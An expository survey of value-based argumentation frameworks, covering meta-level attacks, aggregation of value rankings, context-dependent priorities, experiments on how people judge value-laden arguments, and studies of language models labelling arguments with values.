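Carla could reasonably ask Hal why his money should count for more than hers. His answer would be another argument, and she could attack it. Sanjay Modgil's *extended argumentation frameworks* allow for this by letting an argument attack an attack as well as another argument. Modgil and Bench-Capon's *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* explains the idea with two people discussing the weather in London. One says it will be dry because the BBC forecasts sunshine, and the other says it will be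 wet because CNN forecasts rain. These arguments attack each other, so there are two positions.

The first speaker then says that the BBC is more trustworthy. This attacks the CNN argument's attack on the BBC argument, not the claim that CNN forecasts rain. The CNN argument's attack now fails, and the first speaker is ahead. The second speaker replies that statistics show CNN to be more accurate, which removes the BBC argument's attack on the CNN argument. The two claims about reliability are contradictory, so they attack each other, and the debate is tied again. Finally, the second speaker says that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. This removes the trustworthiness claim's attack on the statistical one. Nobody answers it, so the only remaining position is that it will be wet.

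The tax dispute can go the same way. Suppose one speaker claims that equality matters more than enterprise, and another claims the reverse. Each claim protects one policy from the other, and the two claims attack each other, so there are still two positions, each made up of a policy and the priority that supports it. Now the first speaker adds that the government won the election on a promise to put equality first. If nobody answers, equality ranks first and the argument for the tax rise wins. But an opponent could reply that the promise predates a recession and no longer applies. If that reply stands, the tie returns. Or the opponent could say that a finance law passed since then puts growth first, and the two sides would have to argue whether a promise or a law should decide.

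Each new reason for a priority can itself be challenged, so the debate could continue indefinitely. It is settled only when one side makes a claim about priority that the other leaves unanswered. Modgil and Bench-Capon's formal model arranges arguments in levels, where those on one level can attack the attacks between arguments on the level below. The top level has no level above it, so it is an ordinary Dung graph. If two claims at the top attack each other and there are no other arguments on that level, there are again several positions.

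A value-based framework can be modelled on three levels, with ordinary arguments at the bottom, claims such as "life outranks property" in the middle, and whole audiences at the top. With one audience, the result is the same as in Bench-Capon's model. With all the audiences, each attacks the others and supports its own position, and the objectively acceptable arguments are those that belong to every position. The model quickly becomes unwieldy as the number of values grows.

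Modgil and Bench-Capon also show how to turn such a framework into an ordinary Dung graph, so that existing methods apply to it. They replace each attack of x on y with a chain in which x attacks "x is not acceptable", which attacks "x defeats y", which attacks y. Any argument that attacked the original attack now attacks "x defeats y". For example, "life outranks property" attacks every "x defeats y" in which x argues for property and y for life.

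On the rewritten ring, the defender of A can now win without committing herself to a ranking of the values. The opponent says that C defeats A. She replies that red, which A serves, outranks blue, which C serves, and he can answer only that blue outranks red. She then withdraws her claim and replies instead that B defeats C, which holds under any ranking because both serve blue. The opponent cannot respond that A defeats B, because he has just ranked blue above red.

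Under this approach, the last priority claim wins because nobody answered it, but people may fail to answer a bad claim because they ran out of time or didn't think of a reply. Institutions often use a rule to stop the regress. Perelman's judge, for example, takes the values from the legislature, and the parties can't reopen that choice in court.

Verheij (2013), in *Arguments About Values*, extends the debate to the value labels. Bench-Capon's function val fixes which value each argument promotes, and nobody in the debate can dispute it. Verheij uses DefLog, a logical language in which the arrows of the graph are sentences too, so that people can argue for or against them. "A attacks B" becomes A → ×B, where × marks what the arrow counts against. "A promotes red" becomes A → red. A preference for blue then removes A's attack on B:

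(blue > red) → ×(A → ×B).

In Bench-Capon's smallest example this gives the same results as a VAF. Verheij expects that one could prove a general match between the two models, but he doesn't prove it.

His main example is the Dutch tax deduction for mortgage interest. Some free-market liberals objected that it inflated house prices and so harmed a free housing market. The VVD, the liberal party that led the government at the time, defended the deduction because it softened the high tax rates on large incomes. The policy therefore demotes one value and promotes another, and the parties can argue about both effects.

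Verheij draws the VVD's preference for low taxes as an attack on the claim that the deduction harms the free market. That seems wrong, because whether the deduction distorts the housing market is a question of fact, and caring more about low taxes doesn't change the answer. Bench-Capon's rule that facts rank first excludes such an attack. A VVD supporter should concede the harm and say that low taxes matter more. The formula above can express this, since it removes an attack between two arguments and leaves their effects unchanged.

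If someone showed that B does not promote blue, the preference for blue would still protect B from A, because the formula doesn't mention what B promotes. DefLog allows a rule to depend on another rule, so a translation could make the protection conditional on B promoting blue, but Verheij's doesn't.

### Combining the rankings of several people

A committee may have to act on one ranking even though its members disagree. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, use the example of three experts advising on whether to ban diesel cars from cities. The experts agree on the arguments and on the value each one serves:

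- ban (environment): diesel cars should be banned;
- artisans (fairness): artisans deserve protection and can't afford new cars;
- subsidy (fairness): the public can subsidise electric cars for artisans;
- charging (infrastructure): electric cars need too many new charging stations;
- building (infrastructure): we can build some charging stations;
- cost (economy): we can't afford any additional costs;
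- health (environment): health matters more than the economy, so we should spend whatever is needed.

The artisans and charging arguments attack the ban. Subsidy attacks artisans, building attacks charging, and cost attacks both subsidy and building. Cost and health attack each other.

To combine the rankings, Lisowski and colleagues use the Borda rule, which gives a value three points for each first place, two for each second place and one for each third place. Economy gets 7 points, fairness 5, environment 4 and infrastructure 2.

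| Whose ranking | Order, highest first | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | economy, infrastructure, fairness, environment | rejected |
| Expert 2 | economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure | accepted |
| Expert 3 | fairness, environment, economy, infrastructure | accepted |
| Panel (Borda) | economy, fairness, environment, infrastructure | rejected |

Expert 2 accepts the ban because both objections to it serve values she ranks lower. Expert 3 thinks the artisans' objection would defeat the ban if subsidies didn't answer it, and doesn't consider cost a reason to refuse subsidies. Under the panel's ranking, cost defeats the subsidy, and the artisans' objection then defeats the ban. So two of the three experts accept the ban, but the panel's ranking, which none of them holds, leads to its rejection. Lisowski and colleagues compare their problem to the discursive dilemma, in which a group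 reaches one conclusion by voting on an argument's premises and a different one by voting on the conclusion directly.

The panel could also skip the rankings and vote on which attacks succeed. Here a majority vote gives the same graph as the Borda rule, but in general it can produce a graph that fits no ranking. For example, three arguments, each with its own value, might attack one another in a ring, and three people might each think that a different one of the three attacks succeeds and the other two fail. Each person has a consistent ranking, but every attack fails by two votes to one. For all three to fail, each value would have to outrank the one before it all the way round the ring, which is impossible. Lisowski and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any fixed quota of votes.

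The panel may also be unable to work out an expert's full ranking if it sees only which attacks she thinks succeed. No attack in the diesel graph joins an argument about fairness to one about infrastructure, so Expert 2's graph would look the same if she ranked infrastructure third and fairness last. If the panel assumes this second ranking, fairness drops to 4 points and ties with environment. Lisowski and colleagues break the tie in favour of environment, so the artisans' objection no longer defeats the ban. The panel now accepts the ban, although no expert has changed her mind about any attack.

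This happens because the Borda rule isn't *independent*. Under an independent rule, the group's order for two values depends only on how each member orders those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, any independent rule that respects unanimous preferences copies the ranking of one member, the "dictator". Lisowski and colleagues derive from this that, among rules that respect unanimity, only dictatorships can guarantee the same result for every set of rankings that fits the experts' graphs. The problem does not arise if there are at most two values, or if every pair of values has at least one attack between them, because each graph then shows all of the ranking that matters.

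They also propose a compromise in which the panel decides in advance which ranking to assign to each possible set of graphs, then combines those rankings and draws the resulting graph. The outcome always fits some ranking, and it is the same whenever the experts submit the same graphs. But someone still has to decide on Expert 2's behalf whether fairness outranks infrastructure, and the ban may depend on that decision.

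Some agreements among the members carry over to the group. If every member ranks life above property, the Borda rule does too, so an attack that succeeds for every member also succeeds for the group. An argument that is objectively acceptable over all possible rankings is also acceptable to the group, since the group's ranking is one of them. But the members can all accept a conclusion that the group rejects. A panel made up only of Experts 2 and 3, who both accept the ban, would give economy, environment and fairness 4 points each. If the rule for ties put economy first, fairness second and environment third, the panel would reject the ban.

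The method assumes that everyone already agrees on the arguments and their values, which Lisowski and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive. Even then, the members need a reason to accept a ranking that may not match any member's own. A fair voting rule may give them a reason to go along with the result, but it doesn't show that fairness matters more than the environment.

### Rankings that change with the circumstances

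These approaches still treat the ranking as fixed once somebody has found it. *CAVA* (Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment), by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, proposes a model for software agents whose priorities change with the circumstances. The model links each value to features that an agent can observe, and records how each option would affect them. A *context* is a set of conditions together with changes to the model, such as adding or removing priorities, that apply when the conditions hold.

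One example is an automatic garden sprinkler with two values. Functioning means keeping the garden watered, and conservation means not wasting water. By default, functioning ranks above conservation. The sprinkler can switch on or stay off, and pairing each option with each value gives four possible arguments. The argument for switching on to water the garden defeats the argument for staying off to save water, because functioning ranks higher. It also defeats the argument that staying off serves functioning, since the garden would stay dry. Switching on is therefore the only acceptable option.

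When it rains, a new context applies. The garden now gets watered whether or not the sprinkler is on, and functioning no longer has priority over conservation, though conservation doesn't gain priority over functioning. Switching the sprinkler on still has an acceptable argument, that the garden will be watered, but leaving it off has an acceptable argument for each of the two values. McKinlay and colleagues call an option sceptically acceptable if it has an acceptable argument for every value that any acceptable argument supports. Only leaving the sprinkler off meets this condition, so it stays off.

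The example doesn't really show that priorities need to change. A gardener who always puts her plants before saving water would turn the sprinkler off in the rain, because running it does nothing for the plants. CAVA has to remove the priority because of how its attacks work. If functioning still ranked first, the argument for turning the sprinkler on to water the garden would defeat the argument for saving water, even though the garden would be just as wet without the sprinkler. Both options would then be acceptable. A rule that used the lower value to break ties on the higher one would give the right answer with the ranking unchanged.

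A drought is a better example because it might lead a gardener to decide that saving water matters more than her lawn. In CAVA, a drought context could reverse the default priority, and it would prevail because a context with more conditions overrides any whose conditions it includes. A heatwave context, though, might put functioning first to keep the plants alive. In a hot drought, both contexts apply and contradict each other, but neither includes the other's conditions. CAVA's rule for combining contexts does not cover this case, so someone has to decide which context to leave out.

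The designer also has to write each context and its priorities in advance, which does not explain why a drought should put conservation first. Modgil's higher levels could represent the choice between the drought and heatwave priorities, with one argument for saving water and another for saving the plants. There too, either argument would win only if it went unanswered.

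## Experiments on how people judge arguments about values

Once someone has ranked her values, a value-based framework gives the set of arguments she should accept. Bodanza and Freidin ran four experiments with students in Argentina to find out whether people accept these sets. The results bear on whether the framework describes how people judge arguments and on whether it is a good standard for judging them. It could be a good standard even if people don't judge arguments that way.

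Value-based frameworks adopt Dung's account of how arguments defend one another. Other researchers had already tested that account on people, and some of the problems they found also occur when the arguments involve values.

### An objection and the reply to it

In Dung's framework, if B attacks A and C attacks B, then A is accepted just as fully as if nobody had objected. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested this on 20 people approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. In one of their examples, A is that the battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt. B is that the battery is new today, so it is working. C is that the garage was closed today, so the battery can't be new. Participants rated their confidence in A's conclusion from 1 to 7. The average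 was 5.9 with A alone, 4.0 with A and B, and 5.2 with all three. Adding C restored some of the lost confidence, as Dung's framework implies, but not all of it.

In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the study online with 130 recruits, 103 of whom finished. The average rating was 5.61 before the objection and 5.21 after the reply, so the incomplete recovery seems to be real.

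Rahwan and colleagues thought that people hold back their own objections for the sake of the experiment until the experimenter raises one. If that were right, showing all three arguments at once should help. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues tried this with a second group, whose average rating was 5.12, no better than before. A third group first read the general rules behind the arguments, such as that a car halts if its battery isn't working. Their ratings were higher throughout, but the gap remained.

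People may instead have read the arguments differently from the experimenters. If a new battery counts against the claim that the battery isn't working, then a battery that isn't working also counts against the claim that it is new or in order. On that reading the attacks go both ways, and Dung's framework no longer guarantees A. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues note that Cramer and Guillaume found participants reading arguments this way in an earlier experiment.

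In a second study, Rahwan and colleagues tested 47 people on a case in which two replies answer the same objection but contradict each other. The original argument is that Cody can't escape by flying, and the objection is that Cody is a bird and therefore flies. One reply is that Cody is a rabbit, and the other is that Cody is a cat. Every preferred extension contains the original argument, but the more cautious grounded extension is empty. Participants' confidence in the original argument recovered about as much as it did with a single reply, whether or not they thought one of the replies was better. Rahwan and colleagues count this in favour of preferred extensions, though with only about two dozen people in each group they could have missed a moderate difference.

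Cramer and Guillaume (2019) got a different result with larger graphs. In *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*, they compared people's verdicts with six rules for choosing which arguments to accept. The best matches were the grounded extension and CF2, a rule that other researchers devised for rings of an odd number of arguments. Some participants seemed to use a simple strategy that matches the grounded extension, and others a more demanding one that matches CF2.

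This disagreement matters less for value-based frameworks than for Dung's. When a ranking of the values breaks every cycle of attacks, all three rules pick the same arguments. How people handle conflicting positions matters only when they rank values equally or haven't ranked them, or when arguments for the same value attack each other in a cycle.

### Different people, different graphs

Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, asked participants to follow two dialogues in five stages. At each stage, participants rated their agreement with the statements and described how the statements were related. The relations they described often differed from the intended ones. Some participants were sure that two statements were connected but unsure whether one supported or attacked the other. Many relied on knowledge they hadn't mentioned, and correct new information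 didn't always change their minds. Polberg and Hunter call these results indicative rather than conclusive, but the results still cast doubt on models such as Bench-Capon's, in which everyone shares the argument graph and disagrees only about the ranking of values.

Rosenfeld and Kraus were harsher in *Argumentation theory in the field* (2014), claiming that the theory's basic principles explain real human argument poorly. According to Bodanza and Freidin, a significant share of the people surveyed in the study accepted arguments that attacked each other. Rosenfeld and Kraus attributed this partly to people wanting to appear impartial. They also suggested that some people don't consider an argument defeated by one that serves a value they rank lower, which is also how Bench-Capon explains accepting both.

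They then tried to predict which arguments people would choose. *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior* analysed more than 130 discussions and 140 questionnaires and again found that the theory predicted people's choices poorly. A later version, *Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, used data from more than 1,000 people. A program that learned from their past choices predicted their top three arguments with up to 76% accuracy.

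Some of the failures may come from how the experimenters drew the graphs. In one of Rosenfeld and Kraus's examples, one person argues for buying an SUV because it's the right choice, and another objects that they can't afford one. Rosenfeld and Kraus drew a single arrow, from the objection to the proposal. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues reply that participants could equally see two opposite conclusions that attack each other. A mismatch between people and a model is then hard to interpret, because either people reason differently from the model or the experimenters drew the wrong graph.

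### Students and the insulin case

Bodanza and Freidin reduced this problem by asking participants about the graph as well as the arguments. In their first experiment, 64 undergraduates from various subjects at the Universidad Nacional del Sur in Bahía Blanca filled in an online form. None had a background in logic or argumentation theory. They read a Spanish version of the insulin case that replaced Hal with a woman called Martina to avoid any effect of gender.

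The students then read four arguments, reworded from Bench-Capon's A to D, which appeal to Martina's need (A), Carla's property (B), replacement afterwards (C) and the excuse of poverty (D). They said which values each argument promoted, compared life with property, marked which pairs of arguments were incompatible and which arguments defeated which, and picked the winners. In the second experiment, 62 students answered a revised form about the same case.

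| Argument | Bench-Capon's value | Linked to that value alone, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Accepted, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | life | 72% | 92% | 59% | 52% |
| B | property | 94% | 94% | 25% | 13% |
| C | property | 1.6% | 21% | 67% | 59% |
| D | life | 11% | 69% | 1% | 4% |

The printed table gives 16% for C in the first experiment, but the text mentions only one student, which would be 1.6%. The text must be right, because 38% linked C to life alone, 31% to both values and 30% to neither, which leaves only 1%. Bodanza and Freidin find the link to life strange and suggest that students saw C as defending A. Their wording makes that reading easy, since C begins with the claim that Martina can take the insulin.

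Most students gave no value for argument D in the first experiment, and 69% linked it to life in the second. The argument was the same, but the second form had a grid of tick boxes instead of a menu. If changing the form can cause such a difference, the function that assigns values to arguments is much less stable than the model requires.

The choice of winners departs even further from Bench-Capon's graph of these four arguments. According to the graph, everyone should accept D because nothing attacks it, but almost nobody did. The most common choice was A and C together (31%), followed by C alone (23%) and A alone (11%).

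However, if D is left out of the graph, every ranking supports exactly A and C. The second experiment suggests why the students disregarded D. When the form asked whether an important argument was missing, 19 of the 62 wrote something, and 11 of those objected to D or insisted that Martina must replace the insulin. One pointed out that Carla's own life would be in danger if she ran out, which is nearly the argument Bench-Capon added to the case as F. So the students may have reasoned sensibly from a larger graph.

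Bodanza and Freidin therefore also tested the model on each student's own account of the case. They took the defeats, values and preferences the student had reported, worked out which arguments the student should accept, and compared the result with the student's actual choice. They did the same with Dung's framework, which ignores values, and with a simple rule under which people accept the arguments that promote the value they prefer, regardless of which arguments attack them.

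| Basis of the prediction | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based framework | 69.6% | 69.4% | 49.1% |
| Dung's framework | 66.4% | 68.5% | 44.6% |
| Preferred value alone | 71.9% | 62.9% | 59.8% |
| Everyone rejects every argument | 62% | 68% | 50% |

The last row is not in the study but can be calculated from the shares of students who accepted each argument, because the published rates match a count of each student's verdict on each argument. In the first experiment, the preferred value alone did slightly better than the value-based framework, but the confidence intervals overlap. In the second, it did worse, and the intervals (66.2 to 72.7 and 60.2 to 65.6) don't overlap. The comparison favors the framework both times, because Bodanza and Freidin applied it only to students who linked each argument to at most one value, 45 of the 62 in the second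 experiment.

Bodanza and Freidin think the drop for the simple rule comes from how they asked about values. The first form asked students to compare life with property directly. The second asked them to rate each from 1 to 10, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's separate ratings can reverse the preference they state in a direct comparison. But the second experiment still counts against the claim in the study's abstract that people's verdicts depend on their values rather than on which arguments attack which. Neither account clearly fits the two experiments better.

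All the rates are low, too. Predicting that every student rejects every argument would have done almost as well as the value-based framework in the second experiment. Predicting that each student agrees with the majority on each argument would have been right about three-quarters of the time in both experiments, more often than any of the models. That comparison isn't fair, because the majority verdicts come from the same answers being predicted, but it shows how little the models captured of the differences between students.

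The more complicated versions didn't help. In the second experiment, letting an argument promote several values gave 67.7%, and so did adding up the importance of those values. Students also didn't use defeat quite as the model does. In the first experiment they reported 238 defeats, and in a third of these the student had marked the two arguments as compatible.

### Whether a failed attack removes the conflict

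The insulin arguments don't make clear which argument attacks which, so the third experiment used a pair in which the direction is clearer. On paper, 56 students read first that X should be convicted because the evidence shows he was responsible for the crime, and then that the evidence can't be used to convict him because it was obtained illegally. Most agreed that the second argument attacks the first (70%), while 18% thought that the first attacks the second. Most agreed that the first promotes evidence (84%) and that the second promotes the legality of the process (71%).

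This directly tests the rule that Bench-Capon uses and Amgoud and Vesic dispute. Under Bench-Capon's rule, someone who puts evidence above legality should accept both arguments. Under Bodanza and Freidin's hypothesis, the conflict remains and she should accept only the argument for conviction.

Nine students saw the two values as expected and put evidence first. Eight of them accepted only the argument for conviction, and one accepted both. This also counts against Rosenfeld and Kraus's suggestion that rankings of values explain why people accept conflicting arguments, since most of the students with the right ranking didn't accept both.

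The overall success rates exaggerate the contrast between the value-based framework and the rival hypothesis. Of the 27 students who saw the values as expected and ranked evidence at least as high as legality, 22% answered as the value-based framework predicts, and 85% fitted the rival hypothesis. But the 85% figure counts anyone who accepted at most one argument, while the hypothesis also predicts that students who rank the values equally will accept only the objection. Counted strictly, it was right for 13 of the 27, or 48%. Neither account explains why, among the students who ranked the values equally, nine chose only the argument for conviction and five only the objection.

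The result of eight out of nine also comes from a small sample to base a theory on. If these students are typical, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. I still think the result is a serious problem for deletion, the rule that drops a failed attack, because the model predicts that all nine would accept both arguments.

This doesn't show that reversal, Amgoud and Vesic's rule, is right. Bodanza and Freidin consider it possible that students thought the two arguments attacked each other, in which case dropping failed attacks would also leave only the argument for conviction. Seven students put evidence first and said that only the objection attacks, and just one of them accepted both arguments, so people who explicitly described a one-way attack behaved like the rest. But they may not have understood "attack" in the technical sense, and the questionnaire asked whether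 an argument "is used to attack" the other, which could mean something different.

### Arguments that every ranking supports

In the fourth experiment, 74 students at two universities judged a chain of three arguments. The first is that X should be acquitted because evidence E1 shows that he wasn't responsible. The second is that E1 together with E2 shows that he was. The third is that E2 was obtained illegally, so it can't be used to convict him. A second version swapped the conclusions, so that E1 indicated guilt, E1 and E2 together indicated innocence, and the illegality of E2 counted against using it to acquit. Each student judged both versions, 35 in one order and 39 in the other.

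Nothing attacks the third argument, so a value-based framework accepts it under every ranking. Only 39% of the students accepted it in the first version and 38% in the second. About two-thirds of those who ranked evidence above legality rejected it. The third experiment had a similar result. The objection about illegal evidence should win or share the win under every ranking, but only 41% accepted it, 27% alone and 14% together with the other argument. In the insulin case, the corresponding argument was D.

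No student chose exactly the set that the model predicts. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the predicted sets always contain two arguments and most students named only one, as the shares for the three arguments add up to little more than 100%. The question asked which arguments they would accept "as winning in this discussion", and people usually think of a discussion as having one winner. If we count a choice as correct when it contains at least one of the predicted arguments, the model was right for about 35% of students. A rule that uses only the preferred value was right 77% of the time in one group and 64% in the other. Bodanza and Freidin don't explain exactly how they scored that rule, and if it lets students who rate the values equally choose anything, its predictions are easier to meet.

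The two versions also tested whether people change their ranking to suit a conclusion. The graph and the values are the same in both, so a student's answers should match. Between 57% and 59% of students chose arguments in the same positions both times. About a fifth changed the relative importance of evidence and legality, and the changes tended to favour the accused, which would mean giving legality more weight when it blocks a conviction and less when it blocks an acquittal.

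That would be a problem for the model, in which the audience already has its ranking before the debate. But the evidence is thin. The change involved seven students in one group and eight in the other, and the shares accepting each argument didn't differ significantly between the versions. Bodanza and Freidin say that the sample may have been too small and plan further work. For now, a bias towards leniency is a reasonable guess.

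### Describing people and setting a standard

The value-based framework described these students' judgments poorly, but it is hard to say how far that extends to other people. All four samples came from Bahía Blanca, and most participants in the first experiment were between 18 and 20. The experiments used only two kinds of story, the insulin case and a criminal trial, a limitation Bodanza and Freidin acknowledge. The confidence intervals show how much the results might vary among similar students reading the same arguments, but not how much they might vary with a different story. The results for D suggest that changing the story could matter more than changing the students. The data are not enough to estimate how often voters in a tax debate would accept an argument that every ranking supports, but they do show that such support can be a poor predictor of acceptance, even in a short and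 simple example.

Bodanza and Freidin conclude that their results don't undermine value-based frameworks as a standard of reasoning. Human reasoning, they write, "cannot, unfortunately, be considered a standard of correct reasoning". One can still treat the model as an ideal audience that ignores unspoken arguments, values and biases. In their view, experiments can suggest improvements to a standard but can't validate it.

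Rahwan and colleagues give experiments a larger role. Researchers usually defend a rule by showing that it gives sensible answers in a few examples, but someone else can often find an example with the same graph where the answer looks wrong. Asking many people would at least replace one researcher's intuition with a broader sample. *SCF2* (2019) follows this approach, proposing a new rule for accepting arguments that is motivated partly by results like Cramer and Guillaume's. It leaves later studies to test whether the rule predicts people's judgments better.

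Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues object that it is unclear when the theory should be revised to fit how people reason and when people should change how they reason. Most people are bad at reasoning about probabilities, but nobody rejects probability theory because of that. The group does allow a weaker requirement, which Prakken has defended elsewhere, that a standard should use concepts people find natural and shouldn't be too hard to follow.

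Rahwan and colleagues suggest that a program trying to persuade people may do better not to bring up an objection, even one it can answer, because confidence in the original argument never fully recovers. This may well help the program persuade people, but it would be bad advice for someone who wants the audience to judge well, so the two goals need to be kept separate.

I think the experiments bear on the standard in one place. Under the model, someone who puts evidence above legality should accept both that X should be convicted on the evidence and that the evidence can't be used to convict him. The eight students who refused to accept both were not making a mistake. The model's answer is odd, and whoever draws the graph should add the second arrow or use another rule for failed attacks. The low acceptance of D, by contrast, seems to come from an objection that the graph left out, which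 is a reason to find out what people would add before calling an argument acceptable to everyone.

A defender of Dung's framework can say that data on persuasion are irrelevant to it, because it models which arguments survive attack, not which ones persuade. Prakken's *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability* separates aspects of an argument's strength along similar lines, following Aristotle's distinction between logic, dialectic and rhetoric. Bench-Capon can rely less on this defence, because he introduced values on the ground that the role of argument in such disputes is "to persuade rather than to prove". He can still claim that a person who accepts the graph and holds a given ranking of values is committed to certain conclusions, but most of the students in these experiments were not persuaded of the conclusions to which they were committed in this sense.

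## Whether language models can supply the values and the rankings

To judge a debate with a value-based framework, someone has to label each argument with a value, rank the values, and work out which arguments an audience with that ranking accepts. In Bodanza and Freidin's experiments, students labelled only a few arguments, and many of their labels changed when the form changed. AI debate would produce far more transcripts than people could label, so a practical system would probably leave some of this work to language models. Researchers have tested models on tasks close to each of the three steps, though mostly for other purposes.

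### Labelling arguments with values

Bench-Capon picked the values for each example himself, such as life and property for Hal and Carla. Researchers who compare many texts usually want a fixed list, and many use the ten basic values that psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to find pairs of values that conflict.

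| Group | Values | Opposing group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure) | Conservation |
| Conservation | security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint in line with social norms), tradition (respect for custom and religion) | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) | Self-enhancement |
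| Self-enhancement | power (status and control over people and resources), achievement (success by social standards) | Self-transcendence |

Some of the values in Bench-Capon's examples don't fit this list well. Equality belongs to universalism, but nothing on the list corresponds to property. A labeller could put property under power, which includes control over resources, or under security. Saving a life would probably come under security. If both values were labelled as security, every attack in the insulin graph would succeed. Even people who put life first would then have to conclude from Bench-Capon's first four arguments that Hal was not justified, and the graph would no longer represent the disagreement it was meant to represent.

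Johannes Kiesel and colleagues published a collection of arguments labelled with human values in 2022. In 2023 they organised ValueEval, a competition for programs that identify the values behind an argument. The programs labelled each argument without using the debate around it.

In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied labelling to whole debates. They took 60 human debates, each on a different topic, from a collection of Chinese competitive debates, and had five AI systems debate the same topics in the same number of turns and at roughly the same length. Four were general language models (GPT-5.4, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2), and the fifth, R-Debater, was designed for debating.

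The method uses a language model for two steps. The model first copies out each passage that gives a reason, and the program pairs it with the claim that the speaker's side is defending. The model then scores each pair several times, from 0 to 1 on each of Schwartz's ten values, and the program averages the scores and rescales them to sum to 1. An argument might end up with 0.5 for security, 0.3 for benevolence and 0.2 for achievement. Averaging these distributions gives one for each turn, one for each side and one for the whole debate.

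To check the labels, three people independently marked the values that each sampled argument expressed, and a value counted if at least two of them chose it. About 74% of the program's labels were among the values that counted, and the program found 91% of those values. Together, these rates give an F1 score of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.64 when Li and colleagues simply asked it for the labels, and BERT, an older language model, scored 0.25.

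An F1 of 0.82 is good enough for comparing averages over many debates, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to do. They say their claims don't depend on whether each label is correct. A VAF's verdict does, and about a quarter of the program's labels were ones most annotators had not chosen.

Li and colleagues found that the AI debates covered slightly more values than the human ones. On average, 4.9 values had at least 5% of the weight in a human debate, compared with 5.4 to 5.6 in an AI debate. The difference was larger within single turns, where they measured variety with entropy, −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the share of value v. Entropy is zero when one value has all the weight, and it rises as the shares become more even. It averaged 1.25 for human turns and between 1.47 and 1.55 for the turns of the five AI systems. If the logarithms are natural, a human turn was about as varied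 as an even split among 3.5 values, and an AI turn as an even split among 4.3 to 4.7. The gap remained after they controlled for length, number of arguments, vocabulary and repetition.

Over whole debates, the gap almost closed, with 1.65 for the human debates and 1.71 to 1.76 for the AI ones. Human debaters seem to take up different values in different turns, while AI debaters put nearly the whole range into each turn. On questions of fact, every AI system's debates were clearly more varied than the human ones, but on questions of value, some systems' debates were slightly more varied and others slightly less.

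Li and colleagues asked 120 current and former members of university debate teams to rate debates from 1 to 7 without knowing their source. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the human debaters for expressing values clearly (6.0 against 5.8) but lower for keeping to a focused core of values (5.5 against 5.9). In direct comparisons that included a human debate, the judges rated the human debate as more focused 74% of the time.

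A turn that covers several values can still fit Bench-Capon's model, since it may contain several arguments that serve one value each. A single argument that serves several values is a problem for the model, but Li and colleagues measured variety only for turns and larger units. Their examples suggest that both cases occur. On whether love is a necessity for humanity, R-Debater argued in one sentence that love shapes personality, sustains society and gives life meaning, and the program found achievement, security and benevolence in it. Even the human debaters' sentences on this topic mostly combined universalism with benevolence.

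Keeping only the largest share would give each argument the single value that a VAF requires, but the choice can be arbitrary. Suppose an argument has shares of 0.36 for security, 0.34 for benevolence and 0.30 for achievement, and an argument for self-direction attacks it. For an audience that ranks benevolence first, then self-direction, then security, the attack succeeds if the label is security and fails if it is benevolence, so a difference of 0.02 between two shares would decide the outcome. Models that allow several values per argument avoid this choice, but they need a rule for combining them.

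Another solution is to split R-Debater's sentence into three arguments with one value each. This keeps the original model, but an opponent then has to answer all three. It also rewards a debater for mentioning many values in every turn, because most audiences will rank at least one of them highly.

The number of values a model assigns also depends on its instructions. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, told GPT-4o to choose five values for every argument from a list of 301. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, told it to name the one core value behind each option in a personal dilemma, which is closer to what a VAF needs. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92%. This was an easier test than Li and colleagues' because the checkers saw GPT-4o's label and reasons and only had to judge whether the label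 was appropriate. If errors are independent, a 92% acceptance rate means that all four labels in a graph of four arguments would be acceptable only about 72% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that giving each option one value is a simplification.

### Finding a ranking

People can supply the ranking in a VAF, so the language model doesn't need one of its own. But if a model judges a debate without a stated ranking, its verdict will depend on the priorities it happens to apply. Several studies have tested whether those priorities stay the same when the situation changes.

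Nair and Wang compared short answers with long ones in five families of small open models (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo, with 7 to 9 billion parameters), before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose her health status. Each action came with a set of values, and the researchers used TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games, to turn the choices into a score for each value. For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of their own preferences, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

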